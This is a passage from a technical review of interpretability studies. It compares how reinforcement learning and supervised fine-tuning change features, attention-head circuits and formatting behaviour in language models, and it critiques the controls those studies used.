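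The non-thinking SFT model's outputs also moved further from the base model's than the RL model's did. Huan and colleagues measured the KL divergence, which grows as next-token probabilities move away from the base model's. The non-thinking SFT model's divergence was 0.372 on MATH500 and 0.283 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, compared with 0.084 and 0.019 for the RL model. They also checked how highly the base model ranked each token the trained models wrote. The average drop in rank was 10.6 places for the non-thinking SFT model and 0.98 for the RL model.

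One of their examples shows how a teacher's habits can spread across domains. When they asked for a resignation email, 158 tokens in the SFT model's response had shifted in rank, including many uses of "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", compared with only 14 in the RL model's response. The SFT response was probably much longer, which would inflate its count, but those words have little use in an email. A model that writes them in every domain could have highly overlapping circuits because of its wording. If an SFT control shows more overlap than the RLVR model, this repeated wording could be the reason.

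Answer format may also make SFT models appear to forget more than they do. HaluEval uses yes-or-no questions to test whether a model can recognise invented information, so guessing should score about 50%. The base model scored 35.7%, the RL model 40.7% and the SFT models 2.3% and 3.3%. The SFT models' scores are so low that they suggest the scoring program couldn't read most of their answers.

### A shared set of features after reinforcement learning

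Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, make the most direct claim that reinforcement learning on mathematics strengthens something other subjects share. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the 47,000 problems that Huan and colleagues used, with GRPO in one run and SFT on Qwen3-32B's correct solutions in the other. Only the problems were the same in both runs, although the paper describes the data as identical. The learning rate was also 50 times higher for SFT than for GRPO.

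They compared the models' features with crosscoders. Each one read activations from a middle layer on 400 million tokens, half from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and half from general text. To recreate the activations, it has a separate output vector in each model for every feature. Shi and colleagues used the sizes of these vectors to measure how specific a feature is to the trained model:

specificity = ‖trained model's vector‖ / (‖base model's vector‖ + ‖trained model's vector‖)

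A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature about equally, and a value near 1 means it belongs almost entirely to the trained model. Most features were near 0.5 after either type of training. SFT produced many features above 0.8 and others close to 0, while RL produced few at either extreme. The pattern was the same in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and in crosscoders that covered the base, SFT and RL models together.

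The teacher's style or the higher learning rate could explain this difference just as well as the training method. Some of the SFT changes may also have little to do with reasoning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* used crosscoders to study SFT on worked solutions, and found that the training adapted features shared by the base and finetuned models and suppressed features only the base model used. Blocking the changes to shared features eliminated the reasoning gain, but blocking the changes to base-only features didn't.

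Shi and colleagues then searched for the features behind the RL models' gains outside mathematics. They tested the models on five sets of questions, with the following scores.

| Test | Guessing | Qwen3-4B: base, SFT, RL | Qwen2.5-7B: base, SFT, RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 25% | 23.6%, 25.8%, 27.2% | 28.4%, 26.4%, 32.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 20.1%, 19.6%, 50.5% | 77.6%, 30.1%, 76.1% |
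| HeadQA (medicine) | 20–25% | 31.7%, 31.2%, 32.7% | 33.7%, 31.2%, 36.1% |
| SciQ (science) | 25% | 78.5%, 51.8%, 89.5% | 86.9%, 79.4%, 90.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | about 25% | 36.0%, 34.4%, 39.3% | 41.9%, 37.0%, 42.5% |

For each test, they selected the questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right. They recorded each feature's activation at the final token in both models and averaged the difference over these questions. They kept every feature whose average was more than 20% of the highest average for that test. The resulting sets overlapped heavily, by more than 80% for some pairs of tests. All five sets shared 50 features for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B.

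Next, they set these features to zero in the RL models and to a high fixed value, 3.0, in the base models. They did this on the selected questions, which the RL model had always answered correctly and the base model always incorrectly. They also selected questions in the same way from LogiQA and PIQA, two tests they had not used to choose the features.

| Test | Qwen3-4B: RL model's loss, base model's gain | Qwen2.5-7B: RL model's loss, base model's gain | Expected gain from guessing |
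|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 46.2, 36.3 | 21.9, 12.5 | 25 |
| CommonsenseQA | 43.9, 36.0 | 24.4, 24.4 | 20 |
| HeadQA | 21.2, 21.2 | 23.8, 14.3 | 20–25 |
| SciQ | 14.0, 38.0 | 44.4, 55.6 | 25 |
| ARC-Challenge | 33.3, 33.3 | 20.0, 40.0 | about 25 |
| LogiQA | 24.5, 23.3 | 24.0, 24.0 | 25 |
| PIQA | 17.6, 28.2 | 11.8, 32.9 | 50 |

All figures are in percentage points. Shi and colleagues conclude that the features control generalization across tasks, and that the base models already contained the knowledge but didn't use it.

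### Why the shared features may reflect answer format

The last column of the table shows the result if the intervention only made the base model guess. The base model's accuracy on the selected questions starts at zero, so guessing can only raise it. On LogiQA and PIQA, the gains were no larger than guessing would produce. On the original five tests, about two-thirds of the gains were clearly larger than that, with the biggest on SciQ. An intervention that only pushed the model away from its first choice would do better than guessing, gaining about 33 points when there are four options. Most of the gains are close to or below that level.

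The losses in the RL models have the same problem in reverse, because those models start at 100% on the selected questions and almost any disruption will lower the score. On CommonsenseQA, reinforcement learning slightly lowered Qwen2.5-7B's overall accuracy, so the model lost more correct answers than it gained. Some of the new correct answers may have been close calls that a small disturbance could reverse.

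Shi and colleagues report scores only for the selected questions. Scores on each full test would show whether amplifying the features makes the base model better or just changes its answers. They also don't say how many questions they selected, and the number may have been small for some tests. For Qwen2.5-7B, the ARC-Challenge results are exactly one-fifth and two-fifths, and the SciQ results match four-ninths and five-ninths after rounding.

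All seven tests are multiple choice, so a feature that helps a model choose an option could appear in every set. Qwen3-4B-Base seems to have had trouble choosing options. It answered 78.5% of SciQ questions correctly but did no better than guessing on CommonsenseQA, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6%. A model with that much science knowledge should know some everyday facts, so it's more likely that it struggled to give its answers in the expected form and that reinforcement learning partly fixed this.

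The way the tests work makes this more plausible. Shi and colleagues scored the five original tests with the lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used testing program, and followed its standard procedures. In an example from the program's guide *your first task*, a multiple-choice prompt ends with "Answer:" and the program compares the probabilities that the model gives to each choice in a fixed list. If the five tests worked this way, the models never wrote a solution, so tags, boxes and response length couldn't have affected the scores. But the final token, where Shi and colleagues measured the features, would have been the same colon in every question, so some of the overlap between tests could come from features that prepare the model to give an answer.

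Some researchers look for reasoning features by finding those active on words such as "wait", which risks confusing a function with its wording. Shi and colleagues avoided that risk by selecting features by their effect on success, but this doesn't exclude features for choosing an option. Reinforcement learning also strengthens features for output format in some cases. Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, found a small set of RL-specific features in Qwen2.5-3B that control whether the model can write structured requests to outside tools.

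A simple check would be to repeat the search on questions that both models got right or both got wrong. If the same features appeared, they would reflect a general difference between the models at the final token, one that exists even when the RL model does no better. Shi and colleagues report neither this check nor a test of randomly chosen features. They also left the SFT model out of this part of the study, so it's unclear whether SFT strengthens the same features.

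Comparing against random features can change the conclusion of a feature-removal experiment. Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, studied Qwen3-4B and a version trained on mathematics with GRPO. When they retrained the crosscoder with other random seeds, features specific to the trained model reappeared. But in 100 paired tests, removing these features had no detectable effect on the task beyond that of removing random features of matched magnitude. This shows that a feature can be reproducible and specific to an RL model without explaining what the model learnt. It doesn't refute Shi and colleagues, who chose their features by activation on particular questions rather than by specificity to one model.

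### How many attention heads stay in the circuit

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, compared attention heads instead of features. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT, then continued from the SFT model with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO. Their RL model therefore had both kinds of training, so the comparison shows what reinforcement learning adds to SFT but not what it would have done alone.

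To find the circuits, they altered chemistry questions by changing the answer key, the molecule or the type of task. They then learnt a value between 0 and 1 for each attention head, which set how much of the head's activation came from the altered question. Training made the altered question's answer more probable, while a penalty kept the number of swapped heads low. The final circuit consists of the heads selected for swapping.

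The answer format matters less here than in most studies. The models didn't have to write a response. Rojas Nunez and colleagues gave each option a score based on the probabilities of its tokens and counted the highest-scoring option as the model's answer. The score for an answer of T tokens is

exp((1/T) × the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities)

so longer options aren't at a disadvantage. No program had to find a box, and no circuit depended on the length of a written solution. Some heads may still handle the options rather than the chemistry, since changing the answer key mainly tests how the model finds the right one.

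The base model's circuit contained 297 heads, or 51.6% of the total, which implies about 576 heads in all. A random set of 296 heads would include about 51% of the base circuit (296/576), and a random set of 265 would include about 46%.

| | RL model | SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in circuit | 296 | 265 |
| Base circuit retained | 68% | 52% |
| Expected by chance | 51% | 46% |
| Retention above chance | 17 points | 6 points |

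At 52% retention, the SFT model kept only about 18 more heads than expected by chance, compared with about 49 more for the RL model. Random sets would typically vary by about 6 heads, so both results exceed chance variation, though the SFT model's does so by much less. About a third of the gap between the two models comes from the RL model's larger circuit.

Searching the unchanged base model twice would also help, because the overlap between the two searches would give an upper limit. The RL model's 68% would mean that its circuit had hardly changed if those searches shared only 70% of their heads, but that it had changed considerably if they shared 95%. Rojas Nunez and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

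To check whether the SFT model had changed more simply because it had learnt more, the researchers grouped models by accuracy on the new task. At low accuracy, SFT and RL models retained similar shares of the base circuit. Above 65% accuracy, the RL model retained up to 15.8 percentage points more. In the strongest runs, the SFT model's retention fell from 63.5% after one pass through the data to 59.0% after two, while the RL model's rose from 69.8% to 72.5%.

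Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning (RL) may restore parts of the circuit that earlier training disrupted. Yet their RL model's outputs differed more from the base model's than their SFT model's outputs did. A model can therefore keep more of its circuit while its answers change more, so output changes are a poor substitute for measuring circuits. Huan and colleagues found instead that SFT changed outputs more than RL did, perhaps because their RL run started from the base model.

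These results show that an SFT control may have lost much of the base circuit for reasons unrelated to the second domain. If the control has less overlap, a researcher can't assume that reinforcement learning created the difference, because SFT may have removed overlap that was already there. The results concern only one circuit for science questions, so they don't show whether science and mathematics came to share more heads.

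### Heads that appear during training

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) used EAP-IG in *Thinking Sparks!* to track circuits in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B during SFT and GRPO on the same collection of mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, they recorded which attention heads were in the trained model's circuit but not in the starting model's. SFT added many heads, about half of them by step 100, and most stayed to the end. GRPO added fewer, and heads entered and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell. The learning rate was again much higher for SFT, at 40 times the rate for GRPO.

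Park and colleagues' prompts make it hard to tell whether these heads are for reasoning. They made the clean and corrupted inputs for EAP-IG from the openings of the models' own responses. For a reasoning model, the clean input might open with a thinking tag and "Okay, so I have this problem", while the corrupted input had the starting model's opening, such as "To determine the". For the starting model, they reversed the roles. The inputs therefore differed in the habits that a format control should remove, so a head that responds to the thinking tag or to "Okay" could be mistaken for a new reasoning head. The GRPO prompt also included an instruction to use thinking and answer tags.

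Park and colleagues tested the heads by setting their outputs to zero. In a 1.5B Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, removing new reasoning heads lowered the AIME24 score from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. Removing heads from a circuit for trivia questions lowered the score to zero. In the 7B version, removing the reasoning heads raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. The effects were much stronger in models that Park and colleagues had trained with SFT themselves, where removing about ten new heads often brought scores close to zero. However, they did not compare this with removing random heads, so it may only show that the model is fragile.

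Heads that appeared during GRPO were strengthened or weakened in the starting model. Making them 1.3 times stronger raised the MATH score from 56% to 60%, but halving their strength raised it to 63%. Halving their strength also lowered the AIME24 score from 13.3% to 3.3%, a loss of three problems. It's hard to attribute a single reasoning function to these heads when both strengthening and weakening them improved the MATH score.

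The study's most useful control may be the comparison of Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode on and off, which needed no training because both modes use the same weights. Park and colleagues found many heads that appeared only in the circuit for the mode without thinking, and none that appeared only with thinking on. Training can't explain this difference. The prompt and the way the response began were enough to change the circuit.

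The two modes differ in how well the model solves problems as well as in format. Accuracy on AIME24 was 80.0% with thinking on and 30.0% with it off. Removing some of the heads found only with thinking off raised accuracy on AIME24 to 36.6% and on GPQA from 44.9% to 49.4%, but lowered it on AMC, another mathematics competition, from 67.4% to 61.4%. Park and colleagues interpret these heads as a broad but inefficient replacement for explicit reasoning. Before comparing a base model with its RL version, a researcher could measure circuits in both modes of a model like this to see how much the circuit overlap between mathematics and science can change without changing the weights.

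### How many runs the comparison needs

Two runs of the same training also produce different models. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured this variation by repeatedly training Qwen3-1.7B to call software functions. They gave each model 500 passages of general text and recorded which features in one layer tended to be active with which features in a later layer. They kept the 10,000 strongest links and defined the distance between two models as 1 minus the Jaccard index of the two models' sets of links.

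| Training | Distance from base model | Distance between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.0571–0.0615 | 0.0344–0.0381 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.0317–0.0356 | 0.0303–0.0334 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0.0354–0.0394 |

The SFT models were clearly further from the base than from one another. The GRPO models were about as far from one another as from the base, although GRPO had improved accuracy on the task. Chen and colleagues conclude only that their method couldn't distinguish GRPO's effect on the links from the variation between runs, not that GRPO had no effect. The GRPO runs also varied in length, and one used a different reward, which adds to that variation. The effect might be clearer with longer training.

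Small changes after reinforcement learning, like those in Shi and colleagues' study, may therefore be partly run-to-run variation. Shi, Huan and Rojas Nunez and their colleagues appear to have compared one run of each kind of training, which leaves no way to measure that variation.

Chen and colleagues also worked out how much evidence repeated runs can give. Suppose a researcher measures one number for each model, such as the overlap between its mathematics and science circuits. If two training methods really have the same effect, the probability that n₁ runs of one and n₂ runs of the other fall into completely separate ranges is at most

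2 × n₁! × n₂! / (n₁ + n₂)!

With one RLVR run and one run of the SFT control, the smallest p-value this test can give is 1, because one of two different numbers is always higher. The minimum is 1/3 with two runs of each, 1/10 with three and 1/35 with four. Reaching the usual 5% level therefore takes about four runs of each, however large the difference in overlap is.

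## Whether features found in reasoning text track reasoning or its wording

Shi and colleagues found their common features by comparing two models on the same questions. More often, researchers run one model on two kinds of text, such as worked solutions and ordinary prose, and call the features whose activity differs most "reasoning features". If the same features are active on both mathematics and science solutions, that overlap can look like evidence of shared reasoning.

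But worked solutions also differ from ordinary prose in wording. Suppose "wait" appears in 60% of the solutions and 2% of the prose. A feature that responds only to this word would rank near the top of the list, and so would a feature that tracks real backtracking. The ranking can't separate the two features, although the word and the behaviour can each occur without the other. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, give the example "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", which backtracks without using "wait". The word also appears in sentences that involve no backtracking, such as "Please wait by the entrance".

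### Inserting cue words into ordinary text

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this problem most thoroughly in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They mainly studied two Gemma 3 models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They repeated the tests on Llama-3.1-8B and two Gemma 2 models. They didn't compare models before and after reinforcement learning.

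Their reasoning text came from worked solutions to hard mathematics problems and from a collection of general questions with written-out reasoning. The ordinary text came from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text. They sampled 1,000 texts from each source, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d:

d = (average on reasoning text − average on ordinary text) / pooled standard deviation

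The top 100 features in each setting became the candidates. Their average d was between 0.68 and 1.04 in the main settings, so their activations on the two kinds of text typically differed by about one standard deviation. This procedure favors features that respond to cue words, because a single "wait" can set a text's highest activation. It is also unlikely to select features that follow reasoning over many steps, because each excerpt is only 64 tokens long.

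For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the words and short phrases that activated it most and inserted a few into ordinary text. They tried eight ways of inserting them, such as putting three words at the start or scattering them through the text, and kept the largest effect. They called a feature token-driven if the insertion raised its activation with an effect size (d) of at least 0.8, partially token-driven if d was at least 0.5, and weakly token-driven if it was at least 0.2. The table shows the range of results.

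| Model and layer | Reasoning text | d of 0.8 or more | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.5 | No clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 17 | Mathematics | 58% | 13% | 19% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | Mathematics | 46% | 12% | 19% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | General | 25% | 14% | 20% | 41% |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | Mathematics | 23% | 6% | 16% | 55% |
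| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | General | 1% | 7% | 35% | 57% |

Across the 14 main settings, 45% to 90% of the candidate features responded to the inserted words, or 29% to 75% excluding weak effects. In the Gemma 2 models, 43% to 56% responded, mostly weakly.

Features that respond to inserted words can still respond more strongly to reasoning text. In layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, the insertions closed 94% of the gap in average activation between ordinary and reasoning text, but only 36% of the gap in the median. A few very active features probably account for most of the average.

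Ma and colleagues compared the altered texts with unaltered ones, so part of the effect could come from the disruption of adding any words. Adding unrelated words to other copies would measure that part. A feature that tracks backtracking might also respond to an inserted "wait", because the word usually signals backtracking. The test therefore shows that the words are enough to activate a feature, but the feature could also respond to reasoning.

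### Rewriting the reasoning without its usual phrases

Ma and colleagues then took up to 20 candidate features per setting that had shown no clear effect and used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to propose what each one detects. Gemini also wrote texts without reasoning that should activate the feature, and paraphrased the reasoning texts that had activated it most. A text without reasoning counted against the feature if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activation on reasoning text, and a paraphrase counted against it if it produced less than 5% of that maximum.

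None of the 248 features in the main settings met the definition of a reasoning feature, nor did any of the 117 from the other three models. One feature in Gemma-3-4B was highly active on a solution in which the writer planned, in the first person, how to subtract 4 stickers from 7. It was nearly inactive on a paraphrase that did the same subtraction without the planning phrases, but highly active on a description of someone stocking an office break room that used words such as "effectively", "first" and "next".

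The search was demanding. Gemini had up to ten rounds, with five attempts at each kind of counterexample per round, and usually needed only three successes of each kind. A feature that tracked reasoning nine times out of ten could fail. In practice most features failed much faster, with about 75% finished within two rounds. (The paper gives this figure for 153 features and doesn't explain the difference from 248.)

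A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as reasoning. Some paraphrases removed the deliberation along with its wording. In one original, the writer considers which areas of AI research have advanced lately, while the paraphrase states that generative AI is advancing rapidly. Some of the texts "without reasoning" were step-by-step plans, such as how to reach a ruined temple through the jungle. Gemini both wrote the counterexamples and made the final classification, and it would help to know whether any feature could pass the test. The result is strong evidence against a single feature that tracks reasoning regardless of wording, but weaker evidence that these features contain no information about reasoning. Ma and colleagues leave open the possibility that such information is spread over many features.

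### Why sparse autoencoders favour cue words

Ma and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of an activation h:

h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is the direction of a cue that all reasoning texts have in common, and a is its strength. The vector g stands for everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and another. It is random, has an average squared length of 1, and is spread evenly over k − 1 other directions. A sparse autoencoder looks for feature activations z that minimise

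‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the columns of W are the feature directions and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute activations. The second term keeps the number of active features low. If the directions are at right angles, the best solution moves every activation towards zero by λ/2 and removes any that were smaller than that.

Suppose a and b are both 1, there are 100 directions besides the cue, and λ is 0.4. The cue's activation falls from 1 to 0.8, so the autoencoder keeps 64% of its squared length. The other activations have a typical size of 0.1, which is less than the 0.2 penalty, so nearly all become zero. The autoencoder keeps about 1% of their total squared length, even though that total originally equaled the cue's.

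This model assumes that the reasoning texts have only the cue in common. If backtracking had a stable direction of its own, the same calculation would preserve it. Ma and colleagues use the model to motivate their tests, and it can't rule out a reasoning feature.

Features may track wording partly because the autoencoders that find them work token by token. Wang and colleagues trained several autoencoders on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, including one that averages activations over passages of 32 to 512 tokens before encoding them. They picked features for planning, backtracking and three other relations, then removed the verbal cues from test passages while keeping the relation. The passage-level autoencoder's backtracking feature still detected 66% of the passages, while those of the two token-level autoencoders detected under 5%.

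Wang and colleagues also made passages with the cues but without the relation. Their score averaged the detection rate on cue-free passages and the rejection rate on cue-only ones. A standard token-level autoencoder scored 46.6%, below the 50% that a feature that never became active would score. Passage-level autoencoders trained partly to predict a neighbouring passage scored 59% to 64%, which is still far from reliable. The model was reading these passages rather than writing them, so the results don't show what happens inside it when it backtracks in its own solution.

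### Comparing good and bad responses

Comparing good with bad responses to reasoning problems avoids the contrast with ordinary prose, but the two groups can still differ in form. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) selected responses from GRPO training, with rewards between −1 and 3. They kept 1,000 good responses, with a reward of at least 2, and 1,000 bad ones, with a reward of at most 0.5. The median length was 1,211 words for the good responses and 453 for the bad ones. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for these texts.

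The researchers measured how well the features separated the two classes of responses with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when each response lies close to its own class and far from the other, and near 0 when the classes are mixed. The score was 0.005 with all the features. It rose to 0.79 when they kept only the features that individually separated the classes and projected them onto a two-dimensional map. But they calculated the score on the same responses they had used to train the autoencoder and choose the features.

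A classifier given only word and phrase frequencies also separated good responses from bad ones. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random good response above a random bad one, was 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out responses (guessing gives 0.5). The AUC was 0.70 using three structural cues (length, a closed reasoning block and a boxed answer) and 0.60 using length alone. A boxed answer appeared in 99% of good responses and 69% of bad ones. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation mostly reflects whether the response is a complete solution.

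Completeness probably isn't the whole explanation. The classifier still reached 0.83 after digits and answer cues were removed from the text, so it must have used other wording too. The selection rules didn't require the good and bad responses to answer the same problems, so the classifier may also have picked up topic or difficulty. The 0.70 for structural cues is imprecise, with a reported spread of ±0.20. Silhouette and AUC measure different things, so these numbers don't show whether the text classifier matched the selected features.

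Features from a generic autoencoder, trained on ordinary text for the same model, did not separate the classes. The silhouette was 0.012 with all features and 0.02 with the 50 that differed most between the classes. The score of 0.79 therefore seems to depend on training the autoencoder on these particular responses. Nagilla and colleagues would need to train another autoencoder on unsorted responses from the same source to find out whether sorting by reward mattered. Their study is small, and each result comes from a single run.

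### Whether steering settles the question

Researchers who think such features track reasoning can reply that steering them changes the model's behavior. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (*I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, 2026) started from ten words that DeepSeek-R1 uses much more often than ordinary written solutions do. They ranked features by how active they were around these words in the same 8-billion-parameter imitation model that Ma and colleagues later tested. They then examined the top 200 by hand and kept 46 that seemed to reflect uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

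Galichin and colleagues then steered the model by adding one feature's direction to its activations as it wrote, at twice the feature's maximum activation. They report results for seven features, one of which they had chosen because it shortened responses. When they scored the most common of four answers, AIME 2024 accuracy rose from 53.3% to between 56.7% and 66.7%, or one to four more problems out of 30. Six of the seven features raised GPQA accuracy, which started at 50%, by up to 4 points. MATH500 accuracy rose from 93.2% to at most 95.4%, but they had chosen most of the features for their performance on that test.

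Steering usually made responses longer, by up to 20.5%. The feature with the best AIME score made them slightly shorter, so longer responses can't explain its gain. But Galichin and colleagues compared steering only with no steering. Steering with a random direction of the same size would have been a useful control.

Ma and colleagues argue that steering a feature could work even if the feature represents only a cue word such as "wait". Strengthening it would make the model write "wait" more often, and the model may then use abilities it already had to check its work, because a check usually follows that word. More cue words don't guarantee better reasoning. The model that Li and colleagues trained on shuffled steps kept writing such words, yet scored slightly below its starting accuracy. Ma and colleagues also steered three of their top candidate features in Gemma-3-12B, and none improved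 accuracy. GPQA accuracy fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. The last two are below what random guessing would score, so the steering may have stopped the model from answering in a readable form.

A direct test would compare steering a feature with simply making its associated word, such as "wait", more likely. Suppose steering raises the count of "wait" from 10 to 20 per response and accuracy from 50% to 54%. If increasing the word's probability until it appears 20 times also gives 54%, the feature may do no more than produce the word. If steering still helps when the researcher blocks the cue words, it must affect accuracy in some other way.

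Galichin and colleagues also looked for their features after retraining an autoencoder on different combinations of model and text. None of the 46 features appeared when the base model was given ordinary text, and only 4% appeared when it was given reasoning text. When the reasoning model was given reasoning text, 51% to 60% appeared. Cue words in the text are therefore not enough to produce most of these features. But a model that often writes "wait" must learn when to predict it, and that alone could create new features.

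Ma and colleagues used the same autoencoder, and none of the 40 features they tested passed the paraphrase test. But they selected features differently, so their result doesn't directly refute the interpretation of the 46 features.

### Checks for a claim about mathematics and science

Suppose that after reinforcement learning on mathematics, a group of features becomes more active on the model's mathematics and science responses. A researcher can test how much wording alone could explain by training a word-frequency classifier to distinguish mathematics responses written before and after training, then applying it to science responses. If it reaches an AUC of 0.85 on the science responses and a classifier using the features reaches 0.86, the features add almost nothing to what word frequencies provide. They could still track reasoning, since the text contains the reasoning too, but the separation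 isn't evidence that they do. If the models from before and after training are given identical text, as in Nabi's comparison, the word-frequency classifier performs at chance, and any difference in feature activity comes from the models.

For cue insertion, the researcher can take the words that most activate a feature in the mathematics responses and insert them into science text without worked reasoning, such as an encyclopedia entry. These cues should include tags, step labels and phrases such as "final answer", as well as "wait". As a control, the researcher should insert equally common but unrelated words into other copies of the same text. The change in activation is easiest to interpret as a share of the activation gap between ordinary and reasoning text, calculated with both the average and the median.

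In the paraphrase test, the researcher instead rewrites science solutions to remove the cues but keep every step. Someone who hasn't seen the activations checks that the steps are still there. A second set of paraphrases should keep the cues. If activation falls in that set too, the feature may respond less to any text the model wouldn't have written itself.

The choice of text also affects which features a researcher finds. In the Gemma 3 models, the top 100 features for mathematics and the top 100 for general questions had 11 to 32 in common. Random selection would give less than one, so the overlap exceeds chance, but most of each list depended on the text. Wang and colleagues guarded against this by selecting features on one part of their data, confirming them on another, and fixing the features and cut-offs before the final test. To support a cross-domain claim, a researcher can select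 features on mathematics and test them on science. A feature that responds to the word "wait" would pass this test if both domains use the word, so the science set also needs cue-free and cue-only versions.

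## Switching formatting and reasoning features off and on

Researchers can learn what activates a feature by rewriting a text, but to learn what the feature does, they have to change its activation while the model writes. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, did this with features that reinforcement learning had changed, and graded the resulting answers both with and without regard to format.

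### One set of features for a whole training run

Separately trained autoencoders number their features arbitrarily, so feature 500 in one has no connection with feature 500 in another. Du and colleagues instead pooled activations from the starting model and every saved checkpoint, trained one sparse autoencoder on the pool, and froze it. They call this method Fixed-SAE Track. Each feature then stands for the same direction throughout training, and its drift is

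drift = average activation at the last checkpoint − average activation in the starting model

A feature whose average activation goes from 0.2 to 0.5 has a drift of +0.3.

In the main run, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO for 600 steps and saved it every 50 steps, which gave 13 checkpoints including the starting model. The model earned a reward only if the correct number appeared inside answer tags or a box. The autoencoder had 12,288 features, with 32 active at a time.

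Drift was measured at the last token of the prompt, just before the response begins. Every checkpoint received the same prompts, so longer or differently worded responses can't have caused the drift. However, features the model uses in the middle of a calculation may barely activate at that position.

Most of the change occurred in about ten features. The largest drift grew from 0.013 in layer 6 to 0.060 in layer 27, the last or second-to-last of the model's 28 layers. To interpret the features, Du and colleagues looked at the generated tokens that activated them most. Training strengthened features for arithmetic operators, the edges of LaTeX formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of new steps. It weakened features for connecting text and for the objects and units named in a problem. About 86% of the strengthening occurred in the first 50 steps, which is consistent with Xin and colleagues'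 finding that a format-only reward works as well as a correctness reward early in training.

Du and colleagues call the strengthened features formatting scaffolds. This is reasonable for paragraph breaks and LaTeX delimiters, but an operator is part of the calculation as well as its layout, and they list the operator feature first among those strengthened most. The autoencoder also left about 52% of the variance in the activations unexplained, so it could have missed changes to reasoning.

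The strengthened features were less consistent across training methods than the weakened ones. The sets of features weakened most by GRPO and by REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, had a Jaccard index of 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the sets of features strengthened most. Models of 3 and 7 billion parameters showed the same kinds of strengthened features, mostly for paragraph breaks, markdown and LaTeX.

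### Switching the formatting features on

Du and colleagues tested what the strengthened features do by adding the features' directions, multiplied by a dose, to the starting model's layer 27 activations at every token. They then graded each response for strict accuracy, lenient accuracy and whether it put an answer in the trained wrapper (the tags or box).

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Uses the wrapper |
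|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Steered, dose 5 | 7.5% | 25.0% | 31.7% |
| Steered, dose 10 | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Steered, dose 15 | 11.7% | 20.0% | 46.7% |
| Steered, dose 20 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

At a dose of 10, the steered model closely matched the RL-trained one. Most of the gain in strict accuracy came from putting answers the model could already find into the required format. Steering with random directions produced no such peak. An earlier version of the analysis used only lenient grading and larger doses, which made the same steering look useless or harmful.

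The differences in lenient accuracy are too small to interpret. The confidence intervals match a test of 120 problems, so the rise from 27.5% to 30.8% is a difference of four problems. In another evaluation, the starting model scored 30.0%. The abstract's claim that steering recovers "around 80%" of the gain doesn't match these figures, since steering slightly exceeded reinforcement learning on all three measures.

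At most one layer processes the activations after they are steered at layer 27, so steering there probably works much like making step breaks, operators and delimiters more likely at every token. This would be enough to reproduce a change in layout, but it is only weak evidence about what determines where the trained model ends a step.

Longer training had a larger effect. The 600-step run had levelled off because its learning rate had decayed, so Du and colleagues restarted it at a constant rate for another 2,000 steps. Lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% in the starting model to 40.8%, strict accuracy from 5.0% to 40.8%, and use of the wrapper from 10.8% to 98.3%. Format accounts for 70% of the strict gain under Lyu's formula, with lenient accuracy in place of the fixed extractor.

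Some of the 10.8-point gain under lenient grading could still come from formatting. When a response has no box or tags, the lenient grader takes the last number in the text, so a model that finds the right answer and then mentions another number gets no credit. Putting the answer in a box or tags prevents this. Reading the starting model's unwrapped responses would show how often it lost credit this way.

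Du and colleagues also trained models on different sets of problems and tested each model on GSM8K and MATH-500. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Training problems | GSM8K: strict, lenient | MATH-500: strict, lenient |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +23, +5 | +13, +3 |
| MATH | +14, +8 | +6, −1 |
| GSM8K and MATH | +23, +10 | +12, −1 |

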